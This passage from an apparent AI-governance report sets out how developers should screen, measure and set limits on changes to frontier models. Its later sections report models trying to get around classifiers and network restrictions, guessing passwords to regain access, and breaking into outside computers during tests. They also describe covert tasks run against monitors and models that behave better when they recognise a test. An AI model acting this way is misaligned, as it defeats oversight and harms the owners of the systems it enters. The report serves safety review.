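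OpenAI's own trigger for a review is a level of capability. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For the Critical threshold, the commitment also covers development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to follow its recommendations. In May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update a model's report if capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

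| Rule | What triggers the review | Who decides whether a change qualifies | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Any of eight effects on accidents, equipment, barriers or methods | The operator, in a written evaluation | The NRC grants a license amendment |
| FDA change control plans | A modification outside the plan that calls for a new submission | The manufacturer, following a plan that the FDA has authorized | The FDA authorizes the modification |
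| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to think the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | The developer | The developer completes a full assessment, if the change was deliberate |
| SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version | The developer, by its own published criteria if it is large | The developer publishes a report, at the latest on the day of release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical capability level | OpenAI | OpenAI sufficiently minimizes the risks |

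In every row, the organization that wants a change makes the first decision about whether the change needs a review. The rules differ in how easily someone else can find out that the decision was wrong. The NRC receives a summary of each reactor change that an operator made on its own. Under the EU Code, developers record their key decisions and show the records to the EU's AI Office if it asks. SB 53 has no equivalent for a modification that the developer considered insubstantial, so the public may never learn that the developer made such a decision.

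### Changes that the triggers can miss

Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance concentrates on weights, which suggests looking for gaps in how it handles changes that leave the weights unchanged. Four such changes are common.

**A new system prompt** may be written to change a model's behavior, as when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's to reduce its sycophancy. A new prompt could also make a model more willing to help with borderline chemistry requests. The EU Code would cover this if the model's tendencies changed materially, but the developer would have to test the new prompt to know. It is doubtful whether SB 53 would count the same weights with new instructions as a "modified version" of the model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and its examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both forms of further training.

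The EU Code explicitly lists additional tools among the changes it covers. A fixed capability threshold is less reliable for this kind of change because the developer may have tested the model without the new tool. For example, a model that can only describe how to attack a computer network becomes more dangerous when it can run code and access the internet.

A classifier typically gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces complaints from legitimate users but also lets more harmful messages through. An engineer can do this by editing one number, and the model's benchmark scores will stay the same. The EU Code's general test should catch a large enough change of this kind. Its six-monthly update is less certain to, because developers can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what its setting allows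 it to do) have not changed. On a narrow reading, a classifier threshold is none of these.

**More computing power per answer.** Many models solve harder problems when they can work longer before answering, and a developer can raise the limit without retraining. The EU Code also lists this change. SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts only the computing power used in training, so letting a model work longer doesn't move it closer to the law's threshold, even if it becomes more capable.

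The EU Code handles these cases best because its test is based on a change's effects, but it works only if the developer notices them. "Materially" is also a matter of judgment, and a team under pressure to release will tend to judge in its own favor. A practical screen therefore needs both a list of system parts that always get at least a quick look when they are changed and a test of effects to decide what happens next.

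### Models that keep learning

All these rules depend on someone releasing a change at a particular moment. A model that learns while in service may have no such moment. Its weights might update every night from the day's conversations, or it might keep notes that influence its later work. The six-monthly rule in the EU Code would eventually cover the accumulated changes, but the model could change a great deal before then. The Code's requirement to finish the assessment before releasing a deliberate change is hard to apply, because the developer deliberately chose the learning process but may not have chosen any of what the model learned.

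The most workable approach is probably to treat switching learning on as one large change that needs a full review, and to approve it the way the FDA approves a change control plan. The plan would specify what the model may learn from, which parts of the system may change and how much its test results may change. The developer would save a copy of the model at fixed intervals and test each copy before putting it into service. If a result fell outside the limits, users would stay on the last copy that passed.

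Users can deliberately try to teach the model bad habits, so the plan has to include tests with hostile material in the learning data. If the model also keeps separate notes for each user, there are in effect as many versions as users. Testing a copy with no notes is weak evidence of how the model will behave after three months with someone who has patiently worn down its refusals. The developer would have to test copies with long, deliberately manipulative histories, or limit what the notes can affect.

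### A screening checklist

The reactor criteria and the gaps above suggest a procedure that an AI developer could use for any change. Someone who is not on the team proposing the change should answer the questions in writing.

1. Does the change affect the model's weights, instructions, tools, computing power, users or safeguards, the staff who run those safeguards, or the tests that support the safety case? If it affects none of them, the developer can make the change and record it.
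2. Does it belong to a class of changes with an approved plan? If so, the developer follows the plan and releases the change if it passes the plan's tests.
3. If not, the developer runs a short check. It puts the new version and the last fully reviewed version through the same set of tests, with all the tools and settings that users will have. The change needs a full review if the answer to any of these questions is yes or unclear:
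   - Is the model better at tasks that could contribute to a severe event, by more than a margin fixed in advance?
   - Can it act in a new way, or for longer without supervision?
   - Does any layer stop a smaller share of harmful attempts, or has a layer gone?
   - Can many more people use it, or people who face fewer checks?
   - Could it cause harm by a route that the safety case doesn't cover?
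   - Has the developer replaced a test with one that is easier to pass?

If the short check leaves it unclear whether a change needs a full review, the change has to get one, or developers would gain by testing less. Reviewers should also fully review a random sample of the changes that passed the short check. Otherwise, a developer would learn about its screening mistakes only from incidents.

Emergencies need a separate rule. If attackers have found a way around a classifier, the developer should be able to tighten it immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards. The exception should cover only changes that do nothing but add restrictions, because a hurried fix that also loosens another safeguard should be reviewed first.

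The update from version A to version B changes both the weights and the safeguards, so the first question doesn't exempt it from review. No approved plan is likely to cover it either. In the short check, B's weaker refusals are enough to require a full review. Its greater capability also requires one if the gain is in a dangerous field and exceeds the margin. The better classifier doesn't affect the short check, because the full review decides whether it makes up for the weaker refusals. The EU Code would lead to the same result, since B has higher scores and a weaker safeguard and could hardly count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with A.

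The developer could, however, add the new classifier to version A first. If version A then blocks at least as many harmful attempts of every kind as before, this change would need only a short check. Users would benefit sooner, and the developer would learn how the classifier performs in real use before depending on it for B. The developer couldn't then count the same improvement again in B's favor, because the base risk would already be lower and B's incremental risk correspondingly higher.

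### Large changes made in small steps

Splitting an update can also be a way to avoid review. Take an invented company whose classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and whose screen calls for a full review if a change raises any miss rate by more than a tenth. The company wants to relax the classifier until it misses about 4%. Done at once, that would be a 100% increase and would certainly need a review. Done in eight steps, each raising the miss rate by 9%, it would never need one:

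2% × 1.09⁸ ≈ 3.99%

A company can also spread a change across several layers. If the miss rates of the refusals, the classifier and the account monitoring each rise by 9%, and the layers fail independently, about 30% more harmful attempts get past all three (1.09³ ≈ 1.30). This can happen unintentionally if three teams each make a reasonable adjustment in the same month.

The reactor rule offers only partial protection. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the safety analysis report counts as already including the changes that the operator has evaluated since the last update. This helps operators notice when a new change interacts badly with a recent one, but the baseline moves with each change, and the rule doesn't limit the cumulative change. The EU Code is stronger here because it requires comparison with a reference model that has usually been through the full assessment. This makes it harder to build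 a long chain of models that each qualify by resembling the one before.

The remedy is to measure every change against the last fully reviewed version. In the example, the first step raises the miss rate to 2.18%, which is 9% above the reviewed level and needs only a short check. The second raises it to 2.38%, which is 19% above the reviewed level, so the company has to stop for a full review. The screen should apply the same limit to the estimated share of attempts that get past all the layers, to catch changes spread among teams. It should also count changes as one if the developer plans them together for a common purpose, and require a full review after a fixed period, such as six months, whatever the short checks have found.

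A trivial change will sometimes set off a full review merely because it came last, and developers may object to this. They can reduce the inconvenience by scheduling a review before the allowance runs out, and a change that brings the total back down could still go ahead. Measuring from a fixed point also helps even when nobody is trying to evade review. Tests of AI models give slightly different results each time, so a 9% increase may be too small to detect. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, it could miss all eight steps, whereas a doubling since the last review would be much easier to see.

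## Choosing what to measure

A full review of version B starts with choosing what to measure. Severe events are too rare to count, so the reviewer has to compare A and B on something the developer can estimate or count today. The choice matters because teams work to improve whatever figure the reviewer uses, and some ways of improving a figure do not reduce the danger.

### Four families of measure

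Expected harm, in deaths or money per year, is the most complete measure. An analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of each kind of event by the harm it would do and adds up the results:

expected harm = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₙhₙ

Here f is the frequency of one kind of event and h is the harm from one occurrence. Unlike incremental risk, the total also reflects changes in severity, but it depends heavily on the worst and least understood events. An attack that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year contributes one expected death a year, as does a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 10 million chance. Nobody has data on the catastrophe. If its true chance is 1 in 1 million, the total for the two events rises from two expected deaths a year to eleven.

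Base risk and incremental risk are based on the frequency of severe events, which is easier to estimate because the analyst only has to decide which events are bad enough to count. The cut-off is partly subjective. Buhl and colleagues used 1,000 deaths in their sketch of a safety case. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and calls this figure "somewhat arbitrary."

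Surrogate measures track an event earlier in the chain from the model to harm, as core damage frequency does for reactors. For AI, an obvious candidate is the number of harmful attempts per year that get past every layer of safeguards. This should be reported as a count, not only a percentage, because wider access brings more attempts. Suppose a service receives 1,000 serious attempts a year and 2% of them, or 20, get through. If a new version cuts the share to 1% but wider access triples the attempts, 30 get through.

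Capability scores are results on tests of skill, such as answering virology questions or finding flaws in software. They require the least data and make up most of what developers publish. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, since it leaves out who might attack, what they would target and how. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that risk estimates are the more principled basis for decisions, but consider them too unreliable to depend on yet. They rank training compute below capability, as a rough filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

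| Measure | Data it needs | How a developer could improve the figure without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Frequencies, and the deaths or costs from each kind of event | Assume milder worst cases, or subtract speculative benefits |
| Frequency of severe events | Frequencies, and a cut-off for severity | Raise the cut-off, or leave out sequences that are hard to model |
| Harmful attempts that pass every layer | Usage records, attack tests and a definition of a harmful attempt | Narrow the definition, or search less thoroughly for attempts that got through |
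| Capability scores | Tasks that someone can grade | Train the model to refuse the test questions while the skill remains, or test it without the tools that users will have |

Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Expected harm and event frequency are the easiest measures to manipulate unnoticed because they rely on the most assumptions that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, but its result is only indirect evidence of harm. A reviewer should therefore use measures from more than one family. If a developer redefines "harmful attempt" to exclude half the cases, its risk estimate will fall, but outside testers will need no more time than before to break the safeguards.

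### What makes a good surrogate

A surrogate for severe events should pass four tests:

- It comes before the harm, early enough for someone to act on it.
- It rises and falls with the harm.
- The developer can measure it in the same way for the old version and the new one.
- It covers most of the routes by which the harm could happen.

Capability scores can be measured before any harm occurs, but they don't always track it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that on automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model with restricted access, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic also had both models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One attempt dropped the requirement to avoid the near-identical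 protein and produced 17 designs, and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. Partly for this reason, Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 at the kind of research that novel biological weapons would require. Three runs are limited evidence, and a model with ordinary scores could just as well turn out to be unusually good at long projects.

A count of harmful answers can also misstate the change in risk. If each answer that gets through is equally likely to lead to a severe event under A and B, a 50% rise in such answers means a 50% rise in risk, whatever that likelihood is. This condition doesn't hold here because B's answers are more useful to an attacker. The reviewer could count only answers that give substantial help, applying the same standard to both versions, but would still have to account for B's answers being more useful on average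 when estimating risk from the count.

Comparing two versions becomes harder as models surpass human performance on the tests. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks and treat failure as evidence that a model was safely below a risk threshold. Opus 5 beat the top human standard on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. On a set of virology questions that include images, human experts averaged 0.22, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Both models scored far above the experts, so it is unclear how much extra danger the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 represents.

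Coverage is probably the hardest test to pass. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that no laboratory test of the filters would have revealed, because a classifier can't stop messages that never reach it. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of traffic actually passes through each layer. If a classifier misses 2% of the harmful attempts it sees, and 1% of attempts bypass it altogether, the real miss rate is about 3%:

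0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298

That figure assumes that attackers are spread evenly across the traffic. If they find out about the gap, they will all use it.

### One measure for prevention and one for containment

Like the NRC, an AI developer could use a pair of surrogates, each a yearly frequency.

For prevention, it could estimate how often breaches occur. A breach occurs when a harmful attempt gets past every preventive layer, such as refusals and classifiers, and the model gives substantial help towards a severe event. If the model itself starts the harmful action, a breach occurs when nothing blocks that action.

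For containment, the developer could estimate the frequency of uncontained breaches, meaning those it fails to stop before the user has enough help to use or the action becomes irreversible. Suppose there are 40 breaches a year and account monitoring stops 90% of them in time, leaving 4 uncontained. If a change slows the alerts so that monitoring stops only 80% in time, uncontained breaches double to 8. A reviewer who looked only at prevention would miss this increase, because the total is still 40.

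Both measures are harder to assess than the two reactor measures. Fuel damage is a physical fact, but two experts may disagree about whether an answer gave substantial help. The developer can limit this problem by having experts grade answers from both versions without knowing which version produced them. A developer may also never learn of a breach, whereas a reactor operator would hardly overlook a badly damaged core. The estimate therefore has to come largely from tests, with real cases as a check.

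Containment is also less effective when the danger is information. A developer can interrupt a model that is attacking a network, but a user who has read an answer still knows it after losing their account. Containment then depends mostly on stopping the user before they have collected enough answers to be dangerous. The developer cannot see later steps, such as obtaining materials and doing laboratory work.

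### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

To estimate either frequency, the developer needs to know how well each layer works, and can start with the miss rate. Developers often publish recall instead, which is the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags, so a recall of 98% is a miss rate of 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a recall test for cyberattacks. This is reassuring about the kinds of example in the test, but a future classifier could be weaker against new attacks and still get the same score.

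A developer can always lower the miss rate by blocking more, so the reviewer also needs the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests that the layer blocks. Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and it published the rate at which each model's classifiers block defensive programming work. False alarms also affect safety. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a miss rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 legitimate ones. Staff who check the alerts will review about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one, which slows them down and creates pressure to relax the classifier.

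Miss rates are averages over a fixed set of attempts, but a determined attacker keeps trying, so developers also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. They usually do this by paying experts to try. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. Anthropic also runs an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to a model, is told when a call is blocked, and can go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well against it as its predecessor, Fable 5. Reviewers need comparisons like this one, in which both versions face the same attacker with the same limit on calls.

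Such results depend on the testers' skill and on what counts as success. Seventy-four hours is not much compared with what a criminal group or a government could spend. Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks, and in 10 of them the testers had divided a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Anthropic can reasonably say its classifiers followed the policy in those cases, but the reviewer still has to consider what an attacker could do with the combined answers.

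When testers find a way past the safeguards, Anthropic grades its severity by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The company said it had found no evidence of a "critical" one for Fable 5.1. These grades help when comparing A and B, because ten narrow weaknesses in B may matter less than one in A that works on every task.

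The important quantities for monitoring are time to detection and time to response. A developer that publishes only its response time can look much faster than it is. According to The Next Web, an access path to some of Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it offered Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the exposure lasted for weeks because detection was slow.

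Detection can also miss incidents entirely. After some of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed these in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

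### Misuse by people and harm by the model itself

Attempts, miss rates and the effort needed to defeat a safeguard are suitable measures for misuse, where a person wants to cause harm and the model may help. A model could also cause harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and users, for instance by sabotaging work or breaking into a system that nobody asked it to enter. Anthropic assesses this separately as alignment risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the concern as autonomous actions by a model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

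For alignment risk, the reviewer needs to know how often the model exceeds its authority, how well it can hide this, and how much it can access, because there is no outside attacker whose attempts the developer can count. On the first two points, Anthropic argued in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model probably had no dangerous, coherent goals and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence.

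Monitoring real use gives a rate of attempted misbehavior. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 before its release, the model occasionally tried to get around classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. In one case, a test copy that had been accidentally logged out guessed common passwords to get back in. Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 10,000 cases in 100 million responses, so the reviewer also needs the total number of responses and the severity of the worst cases. The rate leaves out anything the monitor missed.

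The ability to hide is easier to test directly. Anthropic uses LinuxArena to test whether a model can carry out a covert task without being detected by a monitor. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. Because both the model and the monitor changed, these figures compare complete systems, which is the comparison a reviewer needs for an update like B.

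A model may recognize a test and behave better during it, which can make measures of its behavior misleading. Anthropic saw elevated signs of such recognition in Opus 5, though fewer than in some other recent models, and thought it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions. If training makes version B better at recognizing tests, its results could improve while its behavior in real use stays the same.

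The measures also have to cover a developer's internal work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the three incidents the company reported in July, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards for testing and reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Counting only incidents in the public product would have missed all three.

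### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic sums up its evidence on alignment risk in a word or two. It rated the risk "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5. The rating had already changed before Opus 5.5 came out, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the newer model was more dangerous.

Anthropic based Opus 5's rating mainly on a comparison with Fable 5, which already had a "very low" rating. Opus 5 was not more capable overall, and its alignment looked no more worrying. The model's ability to act covertly did not reduce Anthropic's confidence, and monitoring had found no overtly malicious acts or long-term deception.

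Anthropic then raised its rating to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, it explained that it had become less certain after the disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, though its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, so Opus 5 presumably went from "very low" to "low" in August without any change to its weights. The difference between the ratings of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore doesn't show how much risk the newer model added.

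Earlier, by contrast, the rating stayed the same while the risk rose. Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low" in October 2025. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in 2026, it again rated the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models. Mythos Preview was more capable, worked more independently and was better at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise rated the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

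Any scale made of words can hide an increase in risk, because each word covers a range. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance below 100 in 1 million, and "low" meant 100 to 1,000 in 1 million. An update could raise the risk from 1 to 99 in 1 million and keep the "very low" rating, while another could raise it from 99 to 101 and be rated "low". The first increase would be 49 times as large as the second. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge similar problems with their own scale, which grades companies' safety frameworks from A to F, because the grades depend on judgment calls and neighboring grades can be hard to tell apart.

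A rating in words, such as "very low", can still be the most honest summary when the evidence has no common unit, as with evidence about the absence of dangerous goals and the quality of a monitor. But to approve a change, a developer should state separately how high the risk is, how it compares with the risk of the last fully reviewed version, and how confident the developer is in its assessment. Anthropic's phrase "very low, but higher than" already covers the first two. In August Anthropic became less confident, and because it had only one scale, it had to report this as a higher level of risk.

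### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

Many people in the field distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, with some reason. An estimate of 3.2 in 1 million looks like a measurement even if most of its inputs are guesses. A manager may compare it with a limit of 5 in 1 million and approve the change, although the true figure could be 300 in 1 million. Koessler and colleagues count the difficulty of estimating AI risk among the main arguments against basing decisions on such estimates.

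However, an expert who calls a risk "low" is guessing too, and readers can't tell how large a risk the expert has in mind. A number is easier to challenge, because a critic can ask where each input came from, replace one and see whether the decision changes. The estimate needn't be a single figure. Touzet and colleagues recommend questioning experts in a structured way and stating the uncertainty. They also describe a compromise, used in the British government's National Risk Register, that assigns numerical scores to broad categories of likelihood and impact.

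This reply is convincing for miss rates and detection times, which a developer can measure repeatedly. It is weaker for the yearly frequency of severe events, where a range that reflects the uncertainty might run from 0.1 to 100 in 1 million. Even a range this wide can decide a case if it lies entirely above or below the limit. If the limit falls inside the range, the estimate can't justify approval by itself, and a reviewer given only a single word or figure wouldn't be able to see that.

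## Setting the limits a change must meet

Deciding whether to approve B requires a limit on acceptable risk as well as an estimate of B's risk, and the limit should be set first. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know its size. Fixing the limit in advance makes this harder. The same change can be acceptable under one kind of limit and unacceptable under another.

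### Limits on the total and on the increase

A cap on total risk is the most direct rule. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, total risk is the hardest figure to estimate. A cap also lets a developer raise risk all the way to the cap with one careless update. If the risk is already above the cap, the rule needs an exception for changes that reduce the risk but leave it above the cap, because it would otherwise block them.

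A cap on the risk a change adds is easier to apply than a cap on total risk, because some testing errors cancel out when the old and new versions are compared. The cap should be an absolute amount, because a percentage limit would allow the largest increases in the most dangerous models. Koessler and colleagues give the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Even an absolute cap applies to one change at a time, so it doesn't limit how far a series of updates can raise the total risk.

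A developer could instead allow no increase at all. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a precedent for comparing risks. The rule prevents drift if the measurements are accurate, but it treats the present level of risk as the right one. It is also hard to apply to noisy tests, because if B were as risky as A, it would still look worse in about half of comparisons. Allowing for this noise turns the rule into a small cap on the increment.

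Another approach, from British safety law, is to require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a severe event would cost $100 billion and extra monitoring would prevent 0.0002 events a year, for an expected saving of $20 million a year. The company would probably still have to add the monitoring if it cost $30 million a year, but would not have to if it cost $2 billion.

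Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can stifle innovation. By itself, it also sets no upper limit on risk, so a very high risk would pass if every further safeguard were extremely expensive. Many industries therefore use it only between two fixed limits. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million. Between similar limits, a reviewer could apply ALARP to B by asking why the developer can't restore A's more reliable refusals before release.

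### Comparison with rival models

Some developers also take account of what their competitors allow. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In its May 2025 policy, since rewritten, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but it allows an adjustment only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

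If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on one more model may protect nobody. To rely on this argument, however, the company has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and outsiders often can't tell. An extra model can also add risk even if it is no worse than the existing ones, because some harms grow with the number of users and an attacker may be able to combine two models with different strengths.

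The rule can also let risk rise across a whole industry. Suppose three companies each allow themselves to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market. The first release raises the highest risk to 1.1 times its original level, the second to 1.21 times and the third to 1.33 times. After three releases each, it is about 2.4 times the original level (1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36), and every company has followed its own rule. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would prevent this increase if OpenAI could measure its rivals' safeguards accurately. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep."

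A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023-level technology, from comparisons with a world that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers don't consistently specify which they use. If three models each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. Without any one of them it would still be 75%, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds only 12.5 percentage points. Measured against a world with none of the three, each model alone adds 50 percentage points.

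A developer can use rival models as evidence of how much help attackers already have. It should still compare B with its own last fully reviewed version, because otherwise a competitor's carelessness would loosen the developer's own limits.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on risk but rely mainly on limits on capability, which they can test more reliably. The risk limit helps them set the capability limit. The company defines an acceptable level of risk, models how a capability could lead to harm, and works out how capable a model could be before the estimated risk would exceed that level.

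For example, suppose the limit for one kind of attack is 0.001 severe events a year. The developer expects 20 serious attempts a year, and its safeguards miss 2% of them, so 0.4 attempts a year get help from the model. The model's help can then turn at most 1 in 400 of those attempts into a severe event:

0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.02) = 0.0025

Experts would judge which test score corresponds to the permitted success rate, and that score would become the capability limit. If a better classifier halved the miss rate, the permitted success rate would double to 0.005. A capability limit is therefore meaningful only with a stated set of safeguards.

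Using the same unit of harm for every danger would also help a developer avoid being strict about biology and lax about hacking. The developer must also decide whether a limit covers each source of risk separately or all of them together. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in 1 million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in 1 million for all three combined. An AI developer that applied its whole limit separately to each kind of attack would allow several times the intended risk.

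Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. If a change exceeded a limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but the change would not be refused automatically.

### Limits from Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for making such limits measurable for cyberattacks. It criticizes existing company thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and on strict cut-offs with no probabilities attached. A few companies have used numbers. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI, in an early framework, proposed a limit based on doubling an operator's productivity but later removed it.

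Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. Analysts set the probabilities by combining test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, and a computer recalculates them all when there is new evidence.

Here is a much simplified, invented example. Experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can write phishing messages (fraudulent emails meant to trick people into giving up information) as well as a human expert. If it can, they see a 40% chance that attacks will outpace defenses, and if it can't, a 5% chance. The overall chance is 15.5%:

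0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155

New tests then raise the first probability from 30% to 90%, which raises the overall chance to 36.5%. If the limit on the overall chance were 25%, the developer could work backwards and find that the first probability must stay below about 57%. That would be an intermediate limit on something the developer can test.

Some of the data needed for such a network exist for phishing. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. For many other AI-enabled attacks there is little or no data, and a network soon becomes outdated unless somebody maintains it. Nor can a network be used to choose the 25% figure, and Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide what counts as intolerable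 because statistics can't settle it.

### Acceptance under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice sets out a process for deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it does not set a level. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign up must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. These tiers must be based on capabilities, though developers can add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Developers must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when their models will reach the next one.

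Developers then have to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, for tests that missed some of what the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a developer's limit is 0.01 severe events a year and its estimate is 0.006. If its tests might have missed half the risk, it should double the estimate to 0.012, so the model fails because it exceeds the limit.

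A developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as strengthening the model's safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, then assess the risks again. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain its reasons, its margins and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

The Code also allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate," which can hide how much margin is left. The acceptance rules set no separate limit on how much risk can increase from one version to the next, so a large increase can pass if the resulting risk is still acceptable.

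### Illustrative bands for an AI model

Limiting the increase in risk and the total risk together, as the NRC does for reactors, combines the best features of these rules. The bands below have the same structure and apply to one developer's service, but all the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Added severe events per year | Treatment of the change |
|---|---|
| Under 0.0001 | Accepted, unless the total looks high |
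| 0.0001 to 0.001 | Considered only if the total is under 0.01 |
| Over 0.001 | Not normally considered |

An increase of 0.0001 means one more severe event every 10,000 years, and a total of 0.01 means one event a century. This test covers only risk, so a developer whose change passes must still check the layers of safeguards.

Nobody should adopt these figures as they stand. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on industry and country. If a severe event means 1,000 deaths, the illustrative ceiling of 0.01 is 10,000 times the loosest of those limits.

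A single set of bands also applies the same limits to a disaster that kills a million people as to one that kills a thousand. The Dutch nuclear regulator instead lowers its probability limit faster than the number of deaths rises. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people, and 100 times lower for accidents that kill 100. An AI regulator could similarly set lower bands for the worst events.

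### How acceptable changes add up

Suppose the base risk is 0.001 and the developer makes fifteen updates, each of which adds 0.0006. Every increase falls in the middle band, but together they raise the risk tenfold:

0.001 + 15 × 0.0006 = 0.01

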